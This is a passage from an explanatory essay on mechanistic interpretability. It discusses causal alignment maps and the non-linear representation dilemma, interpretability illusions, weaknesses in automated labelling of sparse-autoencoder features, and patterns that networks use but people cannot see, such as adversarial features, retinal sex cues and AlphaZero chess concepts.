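A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained both linear and non-linear maps. The linear maps were rotations (with reflections allowed), and the non-linear ones were small reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, with rotations, the two stored results were again easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the test no longer seemed to show where the network keeps the results.

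They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they fail its fifth assumption, so the practical problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

Their larger experiment tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification. The model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, stores the result, and uses it to choose a name. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task. Yet with a non-linear map, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. It was lower for the two smaller models after full training, possibly because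 their activations had become harder for the map to use.

The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model encodes the information linearly, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, so these maps too may be computing part of the answer themselves.

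The non-linear maps also had limits. On hierarchical equality, they never aligned the trained network with the algorithm that stores the first object, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, but when they used 1.28 million, its training accuracy never rose above 55%. They concluded that the map was probably too small to learn a function as complicated as the one in the proof.

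### Could readability supply the missing constraint?

A successful swap therefore identifies a representation only if we also assume something about how the network encodes information. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only simple maps, we may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way, but if we allow powerful ones, we may find whatever we look for, even if the network doesn't represent it. Harding's tests require a similar choice about which probes count as plausible.

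Someone who thinks representations must be readable might offer readability as the missing assumption. If only algorithms that people can understand count as explanations, that rules out many arbitrary ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of any network that generalises. If they are right, that is a reason to try readable algorithms first.

But requiring readability restricts the algorithm, and the problem comes from the alignment map. Whether the names go ABAB or ABBA is an easy variable to understand, yet researchers aligned it perfectly with models that had learned nothing. Readability also doesn't help us choose between the algorithm that compares both pairs and the one that stores the first object, since both are easy to understand. Geiger and colleagues could tell them apart only because they had restricted their maps to rotations.

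A map doesn't have to be readable to be acceptable. Geiger and colleagues also applied their method to BERT, an older language model, where a rotation of its 768-dimensional activations contains more than half a million numbers. Nobody can read that rotation, but it is acceptable because it can do so little. Requiring a readable map would rule out the one in the proof, which any reader would see was a huge collection of look-ups, but it would also rule out this rotation.

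Requiring linear maps addresses the problem more directly. A rotation can't look up which objects were in the input, so it leaves most of the computation to the network. Sutter and colleagues note that most work on causal abstraction already assumes that networks encode information linearly.

But some evidence counts against this assumption. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found non-linear representations in recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. They also cite a study in which language models represented the days of the week as points on a circle. Whether the circle counts as non-linear depends on what "linear" means. A linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle, which some researchers think is enough to make the representation linear, but it can't turn the angle into a single coordinate. Either way, linearity is a hypothesis about how particular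 networks work. If we made it part of the definition of a representation, we would rule out non-linear representations without looking for them.

A more general approach is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The map in the proof needs a separate entry for every combination of inputs, so it is no shorter than a list of the results it is supposed to explain. It would fail the standard that Yip and colleagues applied to the pizza networks. But for maps more complex than a rotation and simpler than a giant table, researchers have no agreed way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. They had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe can compute a property that the network never uses, and Sutter and colleagues say that argument remains unresolved.

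### Testing the map on new cases

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee a map that generalises. The map in the proof relies on complete information about the inputs and the network, and they describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning that it fits known cases but captures nothing that applies to new ones. This suggests that researchers should test an alignment on cases not used to train the map.

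Testing a map on new sentences isn't enough if the names in them are familiar. The maps for the untrained Pythia models reached 100% on such sentences. In another experiment, with the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a completely different set for testing. They could no longer align the untrained model, even with a complex map. For the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

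This is the best evidence so far that a constraint other than readability can work, because it separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without requiring linearity. It also fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that what we want to explain about a network is how it generalises. But the evidence comes from one task and one size of model. A sufficiently powerful map might also learn a general procedure for comparing names, and so pass the test with new names while still doing the computation for the network. Testing the same kind of map on an untrained network, as Sutter and colleagues did, gives some protection against this.

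Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want more than matching outputs. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if the intermediate steps it describes closely match the network's activations in each layer. This would rule out an algorithm that gets the right answers in a different way. However, a step such as "the left pair matches" doesn't specify any activations, so someone still has to say which ones correspond to it. That takes an alignment map, which raises the same question about the map's complexity.

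### Swaps that take the wrong route

Causal tests can still succeed spuriously when we allow only linear maps. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping part of a network's activations changes the output as predicted, but through a route the network doesn't normally use for this purpose.

A three-neuron network shows how this can happen. Suppose its input is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The first and third neurons copy the input, and the second is always 0. The network adds twice the second neuron's activation to the third's, and outputs "is" if the total is positive and "are" if it is negative. In ordinary use, the third neuron alone determines the output. The first has no effect on it, and the second would affect it if its activation changed, but it never does.

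Now take the direction that gives equal weight to the first two neurons. It carries information about the subject, because the first neuron does. We import its value from a plural source into a singular base:

| State | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | "is" |
| Plural source | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | "are" |
| Base after the swap | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | "are" |

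The swap works perfectly, although we never touched the neuron the network normally relies on. The swap passed information from the first neuron to the second, which the network otherwise never uses. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network represents number along this direction.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from how researchers evaluate their methods rather than from a basic flaw in the methods. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply.) According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group also argued that whether something is an illusion depends on what we mean by a cause. In the example, the direction is a cause if a cause is anything we could change to alter the output, but not if a cause has to be part of what produces the output in ordinary use. An engineer who only wants to control the network's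 grammar might be content with the direction, but someone who wants to know how the network represents number should not be.

More recent work suggests that the problem isn't limited to such contrived networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, a linear map more flexible than a rotation made it look as if the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that required more flexibility. Choosing among linear maps therefore also involves a trade-off between missing real variables and finding false ones.

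One way to look for these errors is to check whether ordinary inputs also produce the activations that a swap creates. The swapped state in the table has a second neuron at −1, which never happens in ordinary use, and the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof also relies on states that ordinary inputs don't produce. After a genuine swap of the left result from D, E, F, F into A, A, B, C, we would hope the relevant activations look like those for some ordinary input with two mismatched pairs, such as D, E, B, C. This test isn't decisive, because some legitimate swaps also create combinations that no ordinary input produces.

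### When several algorithms fit

Even without a spurious route, a network may match more than one algorithm. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that a single algorithm can align with different parts of a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the same two causal models can align in more than one way.

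Some of this freedom is harmless. An algorithm for the hierarchical equality task could store whether each pair differs, instead of whether it matches, and then check whether the two results agree. It would give the same answer as the original algorithm after every possible swap. So we can label the same state "match" or "mismatch", depending on which value we treat as a yes, and no interchange intervention could give us a reason to prefer one label.

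Geiger and colleagues gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". BERT had to classify whether the first sentence implied the second. They proposed an algorithm that stores whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car", and found a part of the ninth layer that matched it with 100% accuracy. But they could separate that part almost perfectly into two pieces, one for each word, so they concluded that BERT was storing the pair of words rather than the relation between them.

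A further causal test settled whether "taxi entails car" or "the words are taxi and car" was the better description. Readability couldn't have settled it, because both are easy to read. The equality network had passed the same test, when a search for the first object found nothing. A description can therefore get a perfect score and still be wrong about content, but finer interventions may reveal the mistake.

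Joshi and colleagues describe this situation as an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, researchers can't identify a representation of sentiment alone if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts they use. They need texts in which one changes without the other.

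On this view, researchers should say which hypotheses their evidence leaves open, rather than claim to have found the one true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different. Evidence that is enough to answer one of these may not be enough to answer the next. They argue that ignoring these distinctions is one reason findings that hold up in the laboratory often fail on new kinds of input.

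### From having an effect to having a role

Researchers can find part of a mechanism without knowing its functional role. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. In one of their neuroscience examples, temporarily silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's singing. If experimenters permanently destroy the region, the singing also suffers, but later recovers. The immediate effect came partly from the disturbance to other regions, so it was larger than the silenced region's own contribution.

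Causal tests can also understate a part's role. When researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the model sometimes partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. A small effect might therefore mean that the head does little, or that later parts compensated for its loss. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance what operation a part performs, and predict which quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same. The "@@" test on Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to this, because the account of how the model counts characters predicted a specific mistake.

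Combining interventions can reveal more than repeating the same one. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Activity in the front of the brain predicted which movement they would make. When researchers briefly silenced this area on one side of the brain, activity there quickly returned to the correct pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Either side could evidently maintain the plan and restore the other, which no experiment on one side alone would have shown.

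Hu and colleagues also suggest looking for what stays the same across networks and conditions. Studies of language models have found that the algorithm for a task can remain fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when different attention heads carry it out. A map made of look-ups would need rebuilding for each network, so it would give no reason to expect this consistency. But consistency doesn't guarantee that we have the content right. A hundred networks trained on the photographs in the tank story might all have learned to detect morning light. Swaps between those photographs would then have supported a "tank" variable in every network, and only photographs taken at other times of day could have shown that the label was wrong.

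## Does a readable label show that a feature is explained?

The "tank" label fitted every training photograph but was still wrong. Researchers run the same risk when they label millions of features in a language model from a handful of passages each.

### Writing and scoring labels

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. They collected the passages on which a neuron was most active and asked GPT-4 what the passages had in common. A language model then used only this label to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of some text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 meant that they rose and fell exactly together and 0 meant that the label didn't help.

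Guessing an activation for every word takes a lot of compute, so later researchers devised tests that need less. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In "detection", a language model reads the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some words in each passage are marked, and the model predicts from the label whether those are the words that activate the feature.

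Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a test of the first kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label based on up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half did, at varying strengths, and the rest were random passages that did not. The score was the share of passages it classified correctly. For 200 features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on Google's open model Gemma 2, the average score was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

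That figure depends on having equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Suppose that, given a label, the second model picks 90% of the passages that activate a feature and 10% of those that don't. The label scores 0.90. But in ordinary text, the feature might be active in only one passage out of 1,000. Among 100,000 passages, the model would correctly pick 90 and wrongly pick 9,990, so over 99% of its picks would be mistakes.

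### When the strongest examples mislead

A labeller who sees only a feature's strongest activations may miss most of what it responds to. Suppose a hypothetical feature responds to any sudden shaking, but the two passages that activate it most strongly are both about earthquakes. A labeller who saw only those passages would sensibly label the feature "earthquakes".

| Passage | Activation | Expected from the label "earthquakes" |
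|---|---|---|
| An earthquake in Chile | 9 | 1 |
| An earthquake drill at a school | 8 | 1 |
| A plane in heavy turbulence | 4 | 0 |
| A rattling washing machine | 3 | 0 |
| A barman shaking a cocktail | 2 | 0 |
| A tax return | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns of numbers is 0.92 because the label predicts the largest activations correctly, and these affect the correlation most. But the label is right about whether the feature is active in only three of the six passages, and it misses all the weaker activations. The label "sudden shaking" would correctly predict whether the feature is active in all six.

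The original label could still be adequate if weak activations are only noise. We could test this by removing the feature while the model reads the passage about turbulence. If the model's predictions get worse, later layers were using the weak activation, and the label leaves out part of the feature's role. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some of their features had further meanings at low activations, and included some weaker examples when they generated labels.

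The strongest examples also depend on which texts researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a large set of sentences through BERT, chose a neuron in its final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. These sentences seemed to follow a consistent pattern, but a different set of texts could suggest a different description of the same neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the texts, since any common collection covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. If the labeller in our example had searched only airline reviews, the label would have been "turbulence". Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets.

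### Coffee and coffins

Near misses, such as turbulence for the earthquake label, are the hardest cases for a label, and a test set of random passages will contain few of them. Ronge and colleagues looked for near misses in Llama 3.1, whose features another language model, o4-mini, had already labelled. One feature in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff".

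The feature affected the output in the same way. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the start of a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, and it went on to write about a coffin. When they turned the feature strongly down, it used words like "casket" instead. Similarly, a feature labelled as relating to Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as relating to exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on text about photographic exposure.

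Ronge and colleagues think such cases undermine the aim of extracting human concepts, because these features represent strings of characters. But "contains the letters coff" is as readable as "coffee", and it fits both what activates the feature and its effect in the funeral example. The feature therefore had readable content that the labelling procedure missed.

Better labels might not help with some of the other features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been the most active one on its own list, but only two were. One of the five, supposedly for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". Elsewhere in the model, a feature with a label about climate change was active on almost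 97% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common wrong labels are. They also found labels that worked. A feature for regret and sadness was active on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", and when they turned it up, Llama continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. But they found no way to tell good labels from bad ones by reading them.

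### Good scores for random networks

A scoring method should give low scores when a network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They left some models untrained, and in others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of these models and of ordinary trained ones, and used a version of Llama 3.1 to write and test labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

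In the largest model, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for the trained network. The random networks scored relatively low only when the models were small. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish their one-layer model from a random one.

Random networks can have features with accurate labels because they still treat repeated words alike. Each time "tasks" appears in a text, the network starts from the same list of numbers, and random weights don't erase that regularity. Heap and colleagues found a feature in one such network for which "tasks" was the active word in all the passages that activated it most strongly, and another that did the same for "papers". When they removed the regularity by giving a trained model a new random list of numbers every time a word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

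Sometimes the label made a feature sound more impressive than it was, even in a network whose weights were all random. The passages that most strongly activated one such feature mentioned Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The feature was active on the word piece "Stark" every time, but its label described nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

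To separate the trained networks from the random ones, Heap and colleagues tried measuring the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. In the largest model, only the trained version had features with accurate labels despite being active on many different tokens.

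They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing interesting in trained networks. They allow that even a random network does a simple computation, passing on structure already in the text, and that an autoencoder might describe this correctly. If so, "tasks" is a true label for a state that carries information about the text. But the state fails Harding's second criterion, that the system uses the information to perform its task, because a random network doesn't perform any task. A label can therefore be readable and accurate even when the state it describes represents nothing.

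Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, each feature's direction started at random, and its cosine similarity to that starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above during training (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The labels for these features scored 0.88, almost the same as the 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder.

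This autoencoder also matched the ordinary one in a causal test that copies some feature values from a word such as "Tokyo" to a word such as "Paris". If the edit works, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. So a weakness of the label scores may affect some interventions too.

The result is less damaging to sparse autoencoders than it first appears, because the directions could still learn a great deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any particular feature, but turning it 37 degrees towards the feature would raise that to about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score on the causal test fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, which is still surprisingly high. They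 suggest that the trained part of the autoencoder may choose useful directions from a large random collection, but they haven't confirmed this.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The researchers present all these results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not as a reason to abandon them.

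### What activates a feature and what it does

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a feature, but people often read them as descriptions of what the feature does. When Ronge and colleagues amplified a tennis feature in Llama, the favourite sport it named changed from baseball to soccer, and became tennis only when they doubled the strength. A feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model give the American robin as an example of a bird.

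In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels from Bills's project in two ways. They first tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that referred to the concept in its label, and on no others. (The earthquake label would fail this test, because its neuron is active on all texts that refer to earthquakes but also on other texts.) They then tested whether the concept affected the model's output through that neuron. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary language is a good medium for such explanations, and whether single neurons are the right things to explain.

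Sometimes a feature needs two labels to describe it fully. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model became more likely to write about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

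They tried two ways of writing labels for a feature's output. The first method multiplies the feature's direction by the weights the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary. For example, if the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the weights for "war" are (2, 1), the feature adds 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 to the score for "war". If the weights for "peace" are (−1, 0), it subtracts 0.8 from the score for "peace". (The real calculation also rescales the direction first.) The second method amplifies the feature while the model reads random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model writes the label from the resulting list of tokens.

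Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested thousands of features from four language models. To test whether a label described the inputs that activate a feature, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate it and five that shouldn't, and checked whether the first group produced a higher average activation. To test whether the label described the feature's effect on outputs, they amplified the feature and two random ones separately, and collected the texts the model wrote each time. Another language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

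Labels based on activating inputs did better on the first test, and labels based on output did better on the second, often by wide margins. Combining the two kinds usually worked best on both tests, but the best success rate on the second was only about 66% for autoencoder features in the residual stream, and between 45% and 50% for features in the layers of ordinary neurons. The researchers describe the second test as fairly noisy, which may partly explain the low rates.

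They also read the input and output labels of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the trade war. For another 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for the remaining 13 the labels had no clear connection. So an input label that has passed its test may still be a poor guide to the feature's output, and vice versa.

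Output labels can also miss what a feature represents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, and may struggle with features for position. The character counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one such feature. A list of the tokens it promotes might include the line break, but would not show how many characters the model had counted.

### Freiesleben's two conditions

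*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) set out the definition that Ronge and colleagues adopted. Under this definition, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and changing it changes the concept's role in the predictions. For instance, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve ordinary addition problems that it could solve before.

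Freiesleben proposed this standard in a critique of the belief that single units in a network represent human concepts. Some of the evidence for that belief came from a 2017 study by David Bau and colleagues, who compared the part of an image that activated a unit with the part that people had marked as, say, an airplane. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two parts covered, and counted the unit as a detector for the concept if the result was above 0.04. If the unit responds to 100 squares of an image and the airplane also fills 100 squares, an overlap of 8 squares is enough, because 8/192 is just over 0.04. Freiesleben points out that even the best examples they showed reached only about 0.30, which would be an overlap of 46 squares.

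The second condition was also in doubt. When Bau's group later removed units, accuracy on the relevant kind of image fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes the small average as evidence that these units do not represent the concepts. But the network may have redundant units, since one classifier had up to 37 linked to airplanes. If removing all 37 made the network unable to recognise airplanes, the whole group would meet his definition, because he allows the relevant part of a model to be a combination of smaller parts. Freiesleben expects, but does not show, that removing them all would make only a small difference.

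His standard would rule out many of the bad labels described above, but it doesn't distinguish between concepts that always occur together, such as "dog" and "fluffy" in the earlier classifier's training photographs. Freiesleben sees the same problem in another method, where a direction meant to represent basketballs may represent the color orange instead if nothing else in the pictures is orange.

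Like Harding's criteria, these conditions can be met before anyone has written a label.

### Describing activations in sentences

A single label can't express a whole proposition, as Chalmers complained. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in sentences. A description such as "the user is probably a doctor, but the model is unsure" would convey much more than the labels "medicine" and "doubt". It would also be easier to make up, because a model trained to write plausible sentences can produce one whether or not the activations support it.

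Suppose the activations come from a message that mentions a stethoscope. The describing model may detect "stethoscope" in them and infer that the user is a doctor, even though the model under study never made that inference. The description would then be wrong about the model under study, even if the user is a doctor. A powerful probe can likewise infer something that the model did not.

A correct description is therefore better evidence when the describing model could not have guessed it from the text. Researchers could train a network to withhold a particular fact, then test whether the describing model can report that fact from activations on unrelated text. They could also change the activations and see whether the description changes to match, or supply activations from a random network. If the descriptions of the random network are just as fluent and confident, their confidence is little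 evidence that they are correct. If a description says that the network represents the user as a doctor, removing that information should change how the network answers a medical question.

### Labels as hypotheses

The critics may expect too much of labels. In work from Anthropic cited by Ronge and colleagues, Esin Durmus and others suggest treating automatic labels only as hypotheses about what features represent. They found that a feature with a label about discrimination may affect how much a model discriminates, but not necessarily in a predictable direction. On this view, a wrong label is no more of a problem than any other hypothesis that fails a test.

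This seems to be the best defence of labels, because readable labels help people think of tests. Few people could think of a counterexample to a list of 2,304 numbers, but anyone who reads "references to coffee" can suggest trying "espresso" and "coffin". If the label is right, the feature should be active on "espresso" but not on "coffin". If the feature responds to the letters "coff" instead, it should be active on "coffin" but not on "espresso". Testing "coffee shop" wouldn't help, because the feature should be active on it in either case.

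The defence holds only if researchers run such tests. Freiesleben worries that people want to find human concepts in networks and so will notice the examples that confirm them. A collection of strongly activating passages encourages that mistake because it contains no cases in which the label might fail. Korznikov and colleagues recommend comparing every new kind of autoencoder with their partly random ones and treating a high score as evidence only if the random version can't match it.

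A label that passes these tests is good evidence about a feature's content, but it may not explain the computation, as in Smith's example of the Arabic feature.

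## What if people have no word for the concept?

Every method for labelling features uses words people already have. If a feature represented something nobody had a concept of, the labelling model would still write a label, and researchers would see only that the label scored low. Better evidence that networks use unfamiliar patterns comes from experiments in which nobody has to describe the pattern.

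### Image patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are slightly altered images that networks misclassify. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations often change patterns that people can't see but that do help to tell one class of image from another, rather than exploiting random blind spots.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Suppose the task is to tell dogs (y = 1) from cats (y = −1). A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after someone makes the most damaging small change to every image.

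In an invented example, a measure of ear shape is 1 for 90% of dogs and −1 for the rest, and the reverse for cats. If the label y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, the average of y·f(x) is 0.8. If a small change to an image can move the measure by at most 0.1, the average never falls below 0.7, so ear shape is robust. A faint texture might be 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, so its average is 1. But if a change too small to see can move the texture measure by 3, the average can fall to −2. Training that rewards only accuracy would favour the texture over ear shape.

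To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels had no relation to what the pictures visibly showed. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the image slightly to make an existing classifier assign it to that class, and relabeled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "ship", although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a classifier trained in the normal way.

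The altered dog might still contain a faint but visible trace of a ship. A second version of the experiment addressed this by always moving the label to the next class on the list, so that every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer was labeled "dog". A classifier that learned from visible shapes would call the ordinary cats in the test "deer" and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 44%, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns that a person looking through the training set could not have used.

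Millikan's and Neander's approaches disagree about whether these classifiers have states whose content nobody can read, as they did about the fluffy dogs. On Millikan's approach, a state that helps the network answer "ship" may simply represent ships, which is a content people can readily understand. On Neander's, the state represents the pattern itself, which nobody can describe beyond "something typical of pictures of ships".

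### Real properties or artefacts?

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether the patterns are properties of the things in the pictures or artefacts of how networks process images. Their usefulness doesn't settle the question, because artefacts can be useful too. Lens flare, for instance, is a row of bright discs that a camera adds to a photograph taken towards the sun, and anyone who knows how lenses work can use the discs to tell where the sun was. Buckner argued that researchers need a similar understanding of the artefacts of neural networks before they can decide which patterns are worth investigating.

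Some later results favour the artefact view. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that he could make adversarial examples that fooled a classifier but taught a new classifier nothing about ordinary images. At least some adversarial examples therefore exploit accidents of a particular network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the invisible patterns that help ordinary classifiers were much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. If these patterns were stable properties of dogs and ships, we would expect them to help with more than one way of learning, as visible shapes do.

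In a psychology experiment, however, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither contained one. People chose the picture that the researchers had altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. The effect was small, but it suggests that some of these patterns also influence human vision, although people can't report them. That would be odd if the patterns were only accidents of artificial networks.

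The image experiments show fairly convincingly that networks use patterns people can't describe. They are weaker evidence that these patterns amount to knowledge about dogs or ships that people lack. Stronger evidence would be a pattern that nobody had noticed and that turned out to reveal a fact about dogs or ships.

### Differences in the eye that doctors had missed

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. Among other things, it could tell men from women. Given one photograph of each, it gave the man's the higher "male" score about 97% of the time. Eye doctors could not do this and did not know that retinas differed enough to make it possible. The network's answer was readable, but nobody knew what it was based on.

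Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) studied how their own network distinguished male retinas from female ones. They examined images highlighting the areas important to its decisions and wrote down 14 guesses about how the retinas might differ. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up on a third set. In male eyes, the network of blood vessels was longer and had more nodes and branches, vessels covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors identified patients' sex no better than chance, but afterwards they did significantly better.

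The differences appeared in new photographs without the network's help, so they are facts about eyes and not artefacts. It is less certain that the network relied on them. Delavari and colleagues used the network to generate ideas, and a difference could be real without affecting the network's answer. To find out, they would have had to alter the vessels or brightness in a photograph and see whether the answer changed.

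The doctors also needed no new words, since "branch" and "darker" were enough once someone knew where to look. Elana Simon and James Zou found a similar case in proteins. In *InterPLM* (2024), they trained sparse autoencoders on a language model for protein sequences. One feature was active on a short stretch called the Nudix box, including in a protein where the Swiss-Prot database didn't list one but another database did. Biologists already had the concept and just hadn't applied it in that Swiss-Prot entry. Many other features matched none of the database's annotations. Some of these may correspond to unknown biology, but we can't tell which from a missing annotation alone.

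### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Games are a better place to find a new concept, because a program can play them better than any person. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and his co-authors suggest some general pattern on the board prompted the move, and say nobody yet understands what that pattern was.

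Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for such patterns systematically in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, they took positions from its games and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line that it judged to be worse. For each pair, they recorded a layer's activations along both lines. They then searched for a direction v with

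v·z⁺ > v·z⁻,

where z⁺ is a list of activations from the better line and z⁻ is the matching list from the worse one. Suppose the better lines in two positions give (2, 1, 3) and (3, 0, 1), and the worse lines give (0, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 1). The direction (1, 0, 0) satisfies the condition in both cases, since 2 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 1. Many other directions would too, so the search favoured those with few entries other than zero. No step in it called for a label.

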